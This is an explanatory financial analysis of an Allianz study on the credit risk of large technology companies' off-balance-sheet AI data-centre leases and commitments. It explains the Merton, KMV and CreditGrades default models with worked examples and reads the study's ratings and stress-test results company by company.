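Allianz expects leases to become recognised debt "on a fixed schedule through 2031", but the companies' filings mostly give only a range of starting dates.

Oracle's leases have the earliest range of start dates, from late 2026 to its fiscal year 2029, which ends in May 2029. Microsoft's June 2026 filing listed start dates in fiscal years 2027 to 2033, and its latest filing extends the range to 2034. A year earlier, the last start dates were in fiscal 2031. Meta's leases begin between late 2026 and 2036. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet reported a range ending in 2031.

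Spreading each company's leases evenly across its range gives a rough timetable. The amounts below use Microsoft's June figures, Meta's October figures and the $260 billion that The Next Web reports for Oracle. They are undiscounted, so the recorded liabilities would be perhaps a quarter smaller.

| Leases beginning, $ billion | Oracle | Microsoft | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 32 | 24 | 9 | 64 |
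| 2027 | 95 | 47 | 35 | 176 |
| 2028 | 95 | 47 | 35 | 176 |
| 2029 | 39 | 47 | 35 | 121 |
| 2030 | 0 | 47 | 35 | 82 |
| 2031 | 0 | 47 | 35 | 82 |
| After 2031 | 0 | 71 | 174 | 244 |

(Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

On this estimate, about three quarters of the three companies' leases begin by the end of 2031. Allianz's date is therefore reasonable for most of the total, but about half of Meta's leases would begin later. The actual start dates will be less evenly spread, because many of the buildings are still under construction. Moody's expects the companies to wait two to three years before they take control of some of them, which would push more of the starts towards 2028 and 2029.

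The schedule is also less fixed than Allianz's wording suggests. A late power connection delays the handover, which delays the liability and the first rent payment. BTW Media points out that some of Microsoft's leases depend on contractual conditions, so some of the leases in its $329.1 billion total may never begin.

The five hyperscalers have so far signed new leases much faster than their earlier ones have started. According to Moody's, their future payments on leases already in force rose by $73 billion in 2025, from $234 billion to $307 billion, while their uncommenced leases rose by $431 billion. Even if the companies stopped signing new leases today, their recognised lease debt would keep growing for years.

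### Ranking the commitments

Four tests help separate debt-like commitments from ordinary business contracts. The first two, whether the company can cancel and whether the amount is fixed, determine how certain the payment is. The other two are whether the asset can be resold and whether a customer contract covers the cost, either of which would reduce the company's loss if demand for AI disappoints. The ranking below gives more weight to the certainty of payment, because a lender to a company with falling income cares first about what else that company must pay.

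| Rank | Commitment | Can the company cancel? | Is the amount fixed? | Does an asset stand behind it? | Does a customer contract cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long uncommenced lease | Rarely, once the landlord delivers | Largely | Use of the building, which the tenant cannot sell | Sometimes, for cloud sellers |
| 2 | Short lease with a residual value guarantee | Yes, but leaving may trigger a payment | First term fixed, guarantee capped | Yes, the building's value reduces the payment | Sometimes, for cloud sellers |
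| 3 | Take-or-pay contract for cloud capacity or power | No | At least a minimum | Only capacity the buyer can resell | Sometimes |
| 4 | Firm order for chips or servers | Usually not | Largely | Yes, but chips lose value quickly | Sometimes |
| 5 | Cloud commitment that falls if the provider resells | In part | Only a maximum | The capacity itself | Possibly the provider's other customers |
| 6 | Guarantee of another company's payments | No, but it pays only after a default or shortfall | Only a maximum | Often chips or a building | Yes, the other company's rent |
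| 7 | Energy contract with no minimum volume | The buyer can simply buy less | No | Power for the buyer's own use | Rarely |

Long leases rank first because the tenant owes rent for years but does not own the building and so cannot sell it to cover the rent. Moody's adds that a company cannot pledge a leased data centre as security for new borrowing, which makes a lease more restrictive in one respect than debt on a building the company owns. The order in the middle of the table is debatable. An analyst worried about cash in 2027 would rank chip orders higher because they fall due much sooner than most rent.

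Customer contracts protect a company only if the customer can pay. Broadcom has given about $29 billion of support to a special purpose vehicle that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle services its debt with Anthropic's lease payments and would sell the chips if those payments stopped, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*. Broadcom would cover any remaining shortfall. But if Anthropic could no longer pay, demand for AI computing would probably be weak generally, and the chips would fetch a low price.

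Nvidia has made similar promises. In September 2025, it agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave cannot sell by early 2032. Its largest guarantee, of up to $105 billion, covers an Ohio campus of the energy developer SB Energy. According to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), this guarantee takes effect as the leases there begin, declines over 20 years, and requires Nvidia to pay if the tenant becomes insolvent or misses payments. These guarantees rank low among debt-like commitments because Nvidia may never pay anything, but a general slump could trigger several of them at once.

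Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's $3 trillion total from the seven companies' filings and found that guarantees for other companies made up only about 4 percent of it. Most of the rest was the companies' own leases and orders.

The ranking supports KBRA's view over Allianz's broader claim. KBRA adds that the outcome depends on how much of the capacity the companies use and whether their business partners perform, neither of which affects what a company owes on an ordinary bond. The BIS's description of some arrangements as "economically akin to debt" is consistent with this view, because it refers to vehicles like Hyperion's, not to every order for chips.

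Leases alone would add more than the roughly $650 billion of long-term debt estimated above for all eight companies. The five hyperscalers had about $1.1 trillion of uncommenced leases in Moody's September count. With the same 24 percent reduction as Microsoft's finance leases, these would be worth roughly $840 billion when they begin. The Allianz models probably add about $1 trillion of commitments, mainly leases, in which case they overstate the debt-like amount only modestly. If they add the whole $2.6 trillion, they count a large volume of chip orders and service contracts as debt.

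### The comparison with Enron

The Next Web's comparison with Enron has some basis. Enron's credit supported the vehicles that held its concealed debt. Lichtenberg reports that, according to the Fed, today's data-centre arrangements let strong companies support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the strong companies. In both cases the support comes due at a bad time. Enron's obligations to its vehicles grew as its share price fell, and Meta would pay under its Hyperion guarantee only after data centres had lost value.

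Enron's vehicles were quite different from the Hyperion venture. Enron's chief financial officer ran some of its partnerships, and several of its vehicles relied on Enron's own shares to cover losses, so they were weakest when Enron needed them most. Blue Owl's funds are a separate majority owner of the Hyperion venture, and the venture's debt pays for a data centre.

Control is harder to judge. A company generally must record a vehicle's debt on its own balance sheet if it directs the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and bears much of the gain or loss. Meta argues that it does not have to record Hyperion's debt because it is not responsible for finding replacement tenants. But Meta is the only tenant and knows how to run data centres, while Blue Owl is an investment firm. *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, listed this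 accounting treatment as a key audit matter. The label marks an especially difficult judgment and does not mean EY found the accounts wrong.

Disclosure is the biggest difference between Meta's commitments and Enron's vehicles. Meta's filings give the first four years' rent, the renewal limit, the starting threshold and the formula for the guarantee payment. Disclosure does not reduce the obligation, but it lets lenders work out what Meta might owe and ask for a higher spread before anything goes wrong. Enron's lenders could not do this for vehicles they did not understand.

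The filings are weakest on how the risk changes over time. If a company does not think a lease will probably end, it need not update its estimate of the guarantee payment, even if data-centre prices have fallen sharply since it signed. Moody's wants companies to report material changes in that estimate, because a rising figure would give investors an early warning. Without such updates, lenders may have to reassess several companies at once. Barr, the Fed governor, warned that this kind of opacity "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts". Such selloffs would cost bondholders money even if every tenant kept paying its rent.

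## Measuring the distance from default

Whether $1 trillion of leases endangers a group of companies depends on what the companies are worth and how far that value could fall. Allianz measures this with the Merton model, a variant of KMV, and CreditGrades. These are structural models, which estimate the chance of default from the value of a company's assets, how much that value fluctuates, and how much the company owes. All three use the share price to estimate what the assets are worth.

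### Shares as an option on the company

All three models build on the economist Robert Merton's *On the pricing of corporate debt* (1973), which applied the mathematics of options to corporate borrowing. A call option is the right to buy something on a set date at a fixed price, called the strike price.

In the earlier example of a company that owes $50 billion, the shareholders keep $140 billion if the company is worth $190 billion and nothing if it is worth $40 billion. A call option on the company with a strike price of $50 billion would pay the same amount in each case.

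*Portfolio Management of Default Risk* (Kealhofer and Bohn, 1993) describes a corporate loan as two transactions. The lender buys a debt that is certain to be repaid and sells the company a put option, the right to sell its assets to the lender for the amount of the debt. A company that defaults is using this option. Euromoney's *A model is simply a tool* describes the credit spread as the premium the lender receives for selling the option.

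In Merton's formula, *V* is the value of the company's assets, *F* is the debt due in *T* years, and *r* is the safe interest rate. The volatility of the assets, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in their value. The shares are worth

*E* = *V* N(*d*₁) − *F* e^(−*rT*) N(*d*₂)

where

*d*₂ = [ln(*V*/*F*) + (*r* − σ²/2)*T*] / (σ√*T*)

*d*₁ = *d*₂ + σ√*T*

N(*x*) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below *x*. The term *F* e^(−*rT*) is what the debt would be worth today if repayment were certain.

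The distance to default is *d*₂. Its numerator measures how far the assets are above the debt, allowing for growth, and its denominator is the size of one standard deviation over *T* years. The chance of default is N(−*d*₂). Whatever part of the assets does not belong to the shareholders belongs to the lenders, so the debt is worth *D* = *V* − *E*, and the credit spread is

*s* = ln(*F*/*D*)/*T* − *r*

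### Working out asset value and volatility

Analysts cannot look up two of the inputs, *V* and σ. The balance sheet lists most assets at what the company paid for them, less depreciation, but shareholders deciding whether to repay a debt care about what the assets would sell for. Analysts therefore infer both inputs from the share price.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Debt due | Company filings, updated quarterly |
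| Safe interest rate | Government bond prices |
| Value of the shares | Share price times number of shares |
| Volatility of the shares | Past share prices, or prices of share options |
| Value and volatility of the assets | Calculated from the four inputs above |

There are two unknowns, so the calculation needs two equations. One is the formula for *E*. The other links the volatility of the shares to that of the assets:

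σ_E = N(*d*₁) × σ × *V*/*E*

A computer starts with trial values for *V* and σ, calculates the share value and share volatility they would produce, and adjusts the trial values until both results match the market.

For a company with little debt, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the shares are worth $89.8 billion and have a volatility of 33.4 percent, and the company owes $12.5 billion in five years. At 4 percent interest, that debt is worth about $10.2 billion today, so the assets are worth about $100 billion. Asset volatility is 33.4 percent times 89.8/100, or 30 percent.

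The debt figure changes only when a company publishes new accounts, while the other inputs can change daily.

### An invented company

The next table applies Merton's formulas to an invented company with $100 billion of assets, assuming an interest rate of 4 percent. The company starts with $5 billion of debt, or 5 percent of its asset value, which is within the range Allianz reports for the eight companies. Raising the debt to $12.5 billion is a 150 percent increase, about the same proportion that off-balance-sheet commitments add in the study.

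| Debt, $bn | Asset volatility | Years until due | Distance to default | Chance of default | Spread, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 5 | 4.4 | 0.0005% (1 in 210,000) | 0.001 |
| 12.5 | 30% | 5 | 3.1 | 0.11% (1 in 900) | 0.35 |
| 5 | 40% | 5 | 3.1 | 0.09% (1 in 1,100) | 0.35 |
| 12.5 | 40% | 5 | 2.1 | 1.8% (1 in 56) | 8.9 |
| 12.5 | 30% | 1 | 6.9 | Practically zero | 0 |
| 12.5 | 30% | 10 | 2.1 | 1.6% (1 in 62) | 4.2 |
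| 12.5 | 40% | 10 | 1.3 | 9.2% (1 in 11) | 36 |

The extra debt makes default more than 200 times as likely, but the spread remains below half a basis point because it depends on the expected loss per year. In the second row, the chance of default is 0.11 percent and lenders would lose about 16 percent of their money in a default. Multiplying the two and dividing by five years gives 0.0035 percent a year, or 0.35 basis points. A lender holding $1,000 of this debt would lose about 17 cents of market value.

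A model-implied rating changes much more than the spread because rating grades correspond to multiples of the default rate. Dwyer (2009), of the credit-modelling firm Moody's KMV, plots the default probabilities of the A, Baa, Ba and B grades on a scale where each interval is a tenfold increase. A 200-fold increase therefore moves a company more than two intervals toward the weaker grades. The same increase barely affects the spread because the probability of default is tiny both before and after. Even after the extra borrowing, it is about 0.02 percent a year, compared with Kealhofer and Bohn's estimate of around 0.1 percent for a typical high-grade borrower.

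In this example, raising volatility from 30 to 40 percent lowers the distance to default from 4.4 to 3.1, almost exactly as much as a 150 percent increase in debt does. Debt enters the formula through a logarithm, which dampens large increases, whereas volatility changes the size of every standard deviation. Either change alone results in a spread of 0.35 basis points, but together they raise it to 8.9.

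A longer horizon gives the asset value more time to fall. With $12.5 billion of debt and 30 percent volatility, the company has practically no chance of defaulting within a year but a 1.6 percent chance if the debt falls due in ten years. At 40 percent volatility, the ten-year chance is 9.2 percent. The time horizon therefore matters a lot for thirty-year bonds and leases that run into the 2040s.

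These chances work for pricing a bond but are too high as forecasts, because option pricing assumes that assets grow at the safe interest rate, here 4 percent, and investors usually expect a company's assets to grow faster. If the assets grew at 8 percent, the chance of default in the second row would fall from 1 in 900 to about 1 in 2,600.

The result also depends on how the analyst adds the new debt. In the table, assets stay at $100 billion, so the shares lose value as the debt grows. If the analyst instead kept the observed share price and its volatility fixed, the extra $7.5 billion of debt, worth $6.1 billion today, would raise the calculated asset value to $106.1 billion and lower the calculated asset volatility to 28.3 percent. The distance to default would then fall to 3.4 instead of 3.1, and the chance of default would be about 1 in 2,800.

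The second method makes sense if the share price already reflects both the leases and the data centres they will provide. The first is more cautious because it counts the commitments as obligations but assigns no value to what the companies get in return.

### Pimco's argument about AI spending

Pimco strategist Karoui had already applied Merton's reasoning to the same companies in May 2026, arguing that a debt-funded bet on AI makes the shareholders' call option more valuable and the lenders' put option riskier. The investment may raise the value of a company's assets, but the borrowing raises the strike price. Shareholders gain from taking more risk after the lenders have handed over their money, which economists call the asset substitution problem.

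Karoui used the argument to explain why hyperscaler shares had recovered while the companies' bonds lagged. Karoui compared the shares' average return with that of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and divided the average spread on each hyperscaler's longest-dated bonds by the average spread on other long-dated investment-grade bonds. Karoui expected the gap between shares and bonds to last until the companies' borrowing showed signs of levelling off.

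The example of the invented company suggests that the effect is real but too small to explain much of the rise in share prices. With $12.5 billion of five-year debt, an increase in volatility from 30 to 40 percent transfers about $44 million from lenders to shareholders, which is 0.4 percent of the value of the debt but only 0.05 percent of the value of the shares. Shareholders in such a company already own nearly all of the assets, so they can gain little more at the lenders' expense. A large rise in the shares has to come from higher expectations for the assets. Karoui attributes part of the actual rise in share prices to a decent earnings season that eased fears of overspending.

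The argument explains more about the bonds, especially the long-dated ones that Karoui examined. The same rise in volatility lowers the value of debt due in ten years by about 3 percent.

### KMV: a lower default point and a record of real defaults

Merton's model assumes that a company repays all its debt on a single day. Real companies owe money on many dates, and a company in trouble can survive for years if most of its debt is due much later. The credit-modelling firm KMV therefore set a lower threshold for default. According to Nguyen's *Structural Models*, the firm was named after its founders, Kealhofer, McQuown and Vasicek, and Moody's bought it in 2002.

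KMV's threshold, called the default point, is generally close to a company's short-term liabilities plus half of its long-term liabilities, according to Moody's. If the invented company has to pay $2.5 billion of its $12.5 billion debt within a year and the other $10 billion later, its default point is $7.5 billion. Under this rule, an analyst who adds a long data-centre lease to long-term liabilities counts only half of it in the default point.

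In its simplest form, the KMV distance to default over one year is

(*V* − default point) / (σ*V*)

Kealhofer and Bohn give the example of a company with $150 million of assets, $75 million of debt due in a year, and 17 percent volatility. One standard deviation is about $25 million, so the assets would have to fall by three standard deviations to equal the debt.

For companies with very little debt, the distance under this version of the formula depends almost entirely on volatility. Even with no debt, it cannot exceed 1/σ, which is 3.3 at 30 percent volatility and 2.5 at 40 percent. If the invented company starts with $5 billion of debt, of which $1 billion is short-term, its distance is 3.2. Raising the debt to $12.5 billion reduces the distance only to 3.1, but also raising volatility to 40 percent reduces it to 2.3.

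KMV's more important change was to stop relying on the bell curve to convert distance into a default probability. Kealhofer and Bohn's example shows why the curve is a problem. They give the chance of a three-standard-deviation fall as 0.3 percent, which is roughly the chance of a move that large in either direction. The chance of a fall alone is 0.13 percent on a bell curve. It is only about 0.003 percent on the lognormal distribution they say they assume, in which percentage changes compound and the value never falls below zero. Kealhofer and Bohn write that practical work requires measuring the shape of the distribution instead of assuming it.

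KMV converted distance into a default probability by looking up how many companies at a given distance had gone on to default. In an example from teaching slides at HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, 20 of 5,000 companies at a distance of 4 default within a year, so the default probability at that distance is 0.4 percent. A bell curve would give 0.003 percent, less than a hundredth as much.

Past defaults are a weaker guide to risk for the safest companies because so few of them have defaulted. The records also contain few companies that resemble today's largest technology groups. The estimated default probability for such a company therefore depends heavily on how the analyst extrapolates from the range where defaults are common.

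### CreditGrades: uncertainty about where default happens

In 2002, the risk-software company RiskMetrics and three banks (Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan) released CreditGrades. They designed it to reproduce the prices of credit default swaps, whereas KMV had built its model to predict defaults. *CreditGrades Technical Document* (Finger, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2002) explains that standard structural models produce unrealistically low spreads on short-term debt. Because these models assume that assets change value gradually, a company that starts well above the default threshold, or barrier, cannot reach it within a few months.

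In the model by Finger and colleagues, a company defaults as soon as its asset value falls to a set barrier, even if no debt is due that day, whereas in Merton's model it can default only on the repayment date. Finger and colleagues treated the level of the barrier as uncertain because outsiders never know exactly how much a company owes or how much its lenders would recover. The company may therefore already be closer to default than it looks.

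The average barrier is *L* × *D*, where *D* here means the company's debt per share and *L* is the share of its debt that lenders recover on average. Finger and colleagues set *L* at 0.5 and the uncertainty around it, λ, at 0.3, using data on about 300 US companies outside finance that defaulted between 1987 and 1997. With *S* as the share price and σ_S as its volatility, they replace the search for two unknowns with simple approximations:

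*V* = *S* + *LD*

σ = σ_S × *S* / (*S* + *LD*)

The probability of surviving to year *t* is then

*P*(*t*) = N(−*A*/2 + ln(*d*)/*A*) − *d* × N(−*A*/2 − ln(*d*)/*A*)

where *d* = (*V*/*LD*) × e^(λ²) and *A*² = σ²*t* + λ². The λ² in *A*² does not shrink as *t* gets shorter, so some risk remains even over short periods.

The value of λ makes a large difference for a heavily indebted company. If its assets are worth twice the average barrier and have 25 percent volatility, the one-year chance of default is about 1.3 percent when λ is 0.1 and 6.6 percent when λ is 0.3.

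CreditGrades makes almost no difference to the invented company's one-year chance of default. With $12.5 billion of debt and 30 percent volatility, the company has assets about 15 times the average barrier, and its one-year chance of default is about 3 in 10 billion. CreditGrades therefore solves the problem of low short-term spreads mainly for companies with much more debt relative to asset value than the hyperscalers.

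CreditGrades gives the company a five-year default probability of 0.08 percent, slightly below the Merton model's 0.11 percent. The CreditGrades spread is higher than Merton's, at about 1 basis point, assuming that bondholders recover 30 percent of their money in a default. With volatility at 40 percent, it is just under 20 basis points, about twice Merton's. Most of the difference comes from assumed losses. In the Merton model, lenders recover most of their money because the company can default only on the repayment date, and if it does, its assets are often only slightly less than its debt.

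CreditGrades also specifies which obligations count as debt. Finger and colleagues include bank loans, bonds, capital leases (now called finance leases) and pension shortfalls, but exclude accounts payable, the unpaid bills for goods and services already received. An order for chips would not count even after delivery, when it normally becomes an account payable. Adding all $2.6 trillion of commitments would therefore depart from the original method more than adding finance leases early would.

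Kiesel and Veraart's *A note on the survival probability in CreditGrades* corrects a mistake in the original paper's exact survival formula. The formula above is the widely used approximation. It differs most from the exact formula for companies with very high leverage, such as banks, so the choice should matter little for the eight technology companies.

### Low spreads for safe companies

All three models perform worst on companies like those in the Allianz study. The average CDS fee for the eight was about 50 basis points in mid-2026, higher than any spread in the table for the invented company. Market prices compensate investors not only for expected default losses but also for holding bonds that are hard to sell quickly and for the risk of a sudden failure, such as one caused by fraud. Merton's model leaves out sudden failures because it assumes that asset values change gradually.

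Finger and colleagues tested CreditGrades on 6,194 CDS prices for 122 US companies, only ten of which had ratings of AA or AAA. They found that volatility measured over the previous 1,000 trading days, about four years, best matched the volatility implied by CDS prices. But the method tended to underestimate volatility for the strongest companies, and it made persistently large errors for companies including Wal-Mart, Eli Lilly and Exxon Capital. A default at such a company would require a collapse far outside the normal range of its share price, so past volatility provides little information about the risk of default.

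Academic studies find that structural models are better at ranking companies by default risk than at estimating default probabilities. Lando's *Robustness of distance to default* describes the measure's ranking performance as striking, given the model's simple assumptions and its weaker record on the level of default risk. *Forecasting corporate defaults in the German stock market*, by Mertens, Poddig and Fieberg, found that Merton's measure was miscalibrated for German companies and that a statistical score using other data performed better.

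Bharath and Shumway (2008), in *Forecasting Default with the Merton Distance to Default Model*, tested a shortcut that keeps the form of Merton's formula but doesn't solve for the value and volatility of a company's assets. The shortcut predicted defaults slightly better than the full model. The method therefore seems useful mainly because it combines debt, share value and volatility in one measure, not because it solves the equations precisely.

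*Empirical Evaluation of Structural Credit Risk Models* reports that structural models' expected default rates are generally unbiased over one and five years. Even so, a model that predicts the right number of defaults across many companies can still produce spreads that are far too low for the safest ones, because their defaults are too rare to affect the average much.

These findings support the Allianz study's ranking of the eight companies more than its modelled spreads. A gap between a modelled spread and a market price is weak evidence of mispricing. Bharath and Shumway found that default probabilities implied by CDS and bond prices were only weakly correlated with those from Merton's model after adjusting for agency ratings and bond characteristics.

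### Dependence on the share price

A rising share price can hide growing debt in all three models. If the invented company's share value and debt both doubled, its ratio of debt to asset value would stay the same, and so would its distance to default if asset volatility did not change. But the company would still owe the doubled debt if its shares later fell.

CFO, a magazine for finance executives, described this problem in an article on a Moody's KMV study from the years after a stock-market bubble. The median company's long-term obligations had grown by almost half, while its asset value had risen by less than 1 percent. The magazine warned that if share prices lost momentum, many indebted companies could soon be back where they were shortly after the crash.

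A fall in share prices also affects the models in two ways, because it lowers the calculated asset value and usually comes with higher volatility. Kealhofer and Bohn note that the volatility of a company's shares increases sharply as its assets lose value, because the shares become a smaller and riskier part of the total value. Dwyer's data show the effect over time, as the median default probability within a single rating grade varies widely between good and bad years. A company's model-implied rating can therefore depend on which period the analyst uses for each grade's default rates.

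Share prices may contain more information about the hyperscalers' credit than they used to. MSCI's *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (2026) found in July that credit spreads at every hyperscaler except Apple had begun to track share prices closely, widening when shares fell. Such a strong link is unusual for highly rated companies. The link gives analysts a better reason to use share prices to assess these companies' credit, although shares and debt can move together while both are overpriced or underpriced.

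### Treating unlike claims as one debt

Merton's model assumes a single type of debt with one repayment date and no interest payments before then, as Fischer, Kampl and Woeckl (2019) explain. The technology companies' chip orders fall due much sooner than most of their rent. If an analyst enters both as debt due in five years, the model treats the chip orders as less urgent than they are and the rent as more urgent.

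The model also leaves out the risk that a company with valuable assets runs short of cash. KMV's default point partly allows for this by giving short-term liabilities more weight, but it divides liabilities into only two categories, so a payment due in 18 months gets the same weight as one due in 2045.

Guarantees fit Merton's model worst because it treats debt as a fixed amount, *F*, while the amount owed under a guarantee depends on the value of the assets. Through its Hyperion guarantee, Meta has in effect sold a put option on the data centre, and it would probably have to pay when its other AI assets were losing value too. Entering the full $28 billion guarantee as *F* overstates the debt in most outcomes, but using Meta's expected payment instead understates it in the outcomes where Meta is closest to default.

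## Reading the study's results, company by company

Most of the eight companies look very safe when Allianz's models include only recognised debt. Allianz puts their leverage, measured as recognised debt relative to asset value, at 0.2 to 6.8 percent in mid-2026, which broadly corresponds to grades from Aaa to A. The model results roughly match the rating agencies' grades for five of the companies but are weaker than the formal ratings for Meta, Oracle and SpaceX.

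| Company | Modelled credit on recognised debt | Reason for weakness | With commitments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Aaa | – | A |
| Meta | Baa, weaker than its rating | High leverage | Ba |
| Oracle | Weaker than its rating | Volatile shares | No grade in the summary |
| SpaceX | Weaker than its rating | Volatile shares | No grade in the summary |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia | Broadly in line with ratings | – | No grade in the summary |

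### Why three companies look weaker

Meta's leverage is high only by the standards of this group. Meta (2026) reported $83.66 billion of long-term debt at the end of June, less than its $90.26 billion of cash and securities. If Meta is the company at 6.8 percent, its assets are worth about $1.2 trillion and would have to lose 93 percent of their value before the debt exceeded them.

Meta's cash flow is a better reason for concern. Its operations brought in $31.86 billion in the second quarter, but only $784 million was left after capital spending. If that spending grows faster than cash from operations, Meta will have to draw on its cash or borrow more. The models reflect this only through the share price.

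Allianz attributes Oracle's result to its volatile shares, which is surprising for a company that has borrowed so much. Oracle sold $48 billion of bonds between September 2025 and February 2026. Its assets would have to be worth more than $700 billion for those bonds alone to stay below 6.8 percent of their value, and it had older debt as well. Allianz may be using a narrower measure than total borrowing, such as KMV's default point, which counts only half of long-term debt. If so, leverage may explain more of Oracle's weakness than Allianz suggests.

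SpaceX's result is the least reliable of the eight. Its stock market listing was still pending on 2 June 2026, according to Allianz's *Matryoshka market*, so by mid-2026 its shares had traded for a few weeks at most. CreditGrades' designers got their best results with about four years of share prices. For SpaceX, an analyst has to use either a very short price record or a volatility figure from similar companies.

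### How many notches the companies fall

Adding the off-balance-sheet commitments raises the debt burden by nearly 150 percent on average. At Microsoft and Meta it roughly quadruples, an increase of about 300 percent. If 150 percent is a simple average, the burden at the other six rises by an average of about 100 percent.

Allianz reports rating falls of one to two notches, which appear to be whole letter grades. Allianz Trade's German release describes them as "up to two" rating steps, and Analist.nl's article as one to two steps at several companies. On the rating agencies' finer scale, the falls at Microsoft and Meta are larger.

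| Modelled change | Fewest notches | Middle of one grade to middle of the next | Most notches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Aaa to A | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Meta, Baa to Ba | 1 | 3 | 5 |

(Aaa has no steps within it, so the Microsoft row always starts from the same place.)

An average fall of one to two letter grades is therefore about three to six notches. A reader who takes the press releases literally would expect Microsoft to drop from Aaa to Aa1 or Aa2, which are still among the safest corporate ratings.

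Meta's fall is smaller but would matter more, because Ba is below investment grade. The models already placed Meta at Baa, below its formal rating, before Allianz added any commitments, so the commitments account for only the last part of the gap between its modelled grade and that rating.

### Which commitments the models include

The 150 percent probably reflects mainly leases. Allianz Trade equates it with leases in the stress test results, but in the Austrian release, ACREDIA and Allianz Trade present it as the effect of counting the commitments in full.

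As one check using Meta's accounts, the next table shows how many times larger the company's debt becomes when its June commitments are included. The second row uses a wider measure of Meta's recorded debt, the roughly $145 billion implied by Nikkei's July article, *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn on opaque AI funding*.

| Starting debt | Leases added ($279bn) | Leases and contracts added ($628bn) |
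|---|---|---|
| Long-term debt, $84bn | 4.3 times | 8.5 times |
| Nikkei's wider measure, about $145bn | 2.9 times | 5.3 times |

Allianz's "roughly quadruples" for Meta best matches the result of adding leases to long-term debt. Including all of Meta's commitments on the wider measure would also match if Allianz had used the March figures, which give 3.9 times, but Allianz dates its results to mid-2026.

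Microsoft's figures are harder to match. Its starting debt would have to be about $110 billion for $329.1 billion of leases to quadruple it. In June 2025, its bonds and existing lease liabilities totaled about that much, while its bonds alone were closer to $40 billion. Microsoft's result therefore fits if the starting debt includes existing leases, whereas Meta's fits if they are excluded. Allianz may have treated the two companies differently, or it may have used "roughly" loosely.

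Alphabet's figures are stronger evidence that the models leave out most purchase commitments. Morgan Stanley counted $1.7 trillion of these commitments at seven companies, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Alphabet's share was $707 billion, up from $72.5 billion in all of 2025. Suppose Alphabet owed $100 billion before these commitments. Adding $707 billion would raise its debt by 707 percent, which would add 88 percentage points to the simple average increase across the eight companies. Meta's full commitments would add another 94 points, measured against its long-term debt. The average would then exceed 180 percent even if the other six companies had no commitments.

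Leases alone, which Morgan Stanley put at $1.1 trillion for the five hyperscalers, are a better match for the "more than $1 trillion" in Allianz's web summary. If the models do exclude purchase contracts, Alphabet's result is the most likely to change when an analyst includes them.

### The ranking among US corporate borrowers

Allianz also compares the eight companies with US corporate borrowers in general. The strongest is at the 97th percentile, meaning its modelled credit quality is better than that of about 97 percent of borrowers, and the weakest is at the 2nd. The average is near the 62nd percentile, which Allianz calls "barely better than a median credit".

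The eight companies may all be far from the average. For example, if the five companies that match their ratings averaged the 85th percentile and one of the others were at the 2nd, the remaining two would be at about the 35th. Allianz describes the group as split in two.

The models' treatment of volatility probably explains how a company with a remote risk of default can rank among the weakest 2 percent of borrowers. For example, an electric utility with $100 billion of assets, a default point of $40 billion and asset volatility of 12 percent would have a distance to default of 60/12, or 5, under KMV's simple formula. A technology company with the same assets, a default point of $5 billion and volatility of 50 percent would have a distance of 95/50, or 1.9. It would rank far below the utility, even though its assets would have to lose 95 percent of their value to reach its default point,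 compared with 60 percent for the utility.

A low rank can therefore reflect a volatile share price more than heavy debt. The rank is still useful, because companies with volatile shares usually have uncertain futures. But the weakest of the eight may have little in common with the other companies near the bottom of the list, many of which are probably already short of cash.

Allianz adds that rising share prices and unusually low volatility had improved the companies' rank, but that new debt is now eroding that improvement.

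### What the stress test shows

Allianz tested what it calls a severe market repricing, in which share prices fall by 10 percent, volatility rises by 10 percentage points and debt grows by 50 percent. The average distance to default fell by two standard deviations, and the modelled spread rose by about 20 basis points. Recognising the leases increased debt by much more than 50 percent but raised the spread by only about 10 basis points.

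The invented company from the previous section shows why. It starts with $100 billion of assets, 30 percent asset volatility and $5 billion of debt due in five years, which gives a distance to default of 4.4 in Merton's model. Each row below changes only what it lists, and asset value and asset volatility are calculated from the share price, as in practice.

| Change | Distance to default | Difference |
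|---|---|---|
| Interest rate rises from 4 to 5 percent | 4.5 | +0.1 |
| Shares fall 10 percent | 4.3 | −0.1 |
| Debt grows 50 percent | 3.9 | −0.5 |
| Debt grows 150 percent | 3.4 | −1.0 |
| Share volatility rises 10 points | 3.2 | −1.3 |
| Debt falls due in ten years, not five | 3.1 | −1.4 |
| Allianz's full stress test | 2.7 | −1.7 |

This company loses 1.7 standard deviations in the full test, close to Allianz's figure of two. Most of the loss comes from volatility, and the fall in the share price has little effect by itself.

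The average increase in spread is less useful for judging a typical company. The same stress adds only one or two basis points to the invented company's spread, so Allianz's average increase of 20 basis points probably comes mainly from the weakest of the eight. The average of 10 for leases could also come mainly from one company, and Allianz notes that the effect varies widely between companies. For example, an increase of 1 basis point at seven companies and 73 at the eighth would produce that average.

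This test is milder than the word "severe" suggests. US shares fall by 20 percent in the downside scenario that Allianz published in June, twice the fall assumed here. The test's 50 percent increase in debt is also smaller than the 86 percent that the eight companies added in a year. With both of those larger figures, the invented company's distance falls by 2.0 instead of 1.7. The difference is small because volatility still rises by only 10 points, and a 20 percent fall in share prices would probably raise it by more.

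### The comparison with mid-2022

Allianz uses mid-2022 as a real-world version of the stress test. Technology shares had fallen steeply that year and were volatile, while the companies owed far less than they do now. According to IESE Insight, large US technology companies were among the lightest borrowers in the investment-grade market until 2024 and comfortably funded their investment from operating cash flow. The models still showed them as vulnerable in 2022. Allianz concludes that volatility and the time horizon matter more than interest rates or the level of share prices, which agrees with the table above.

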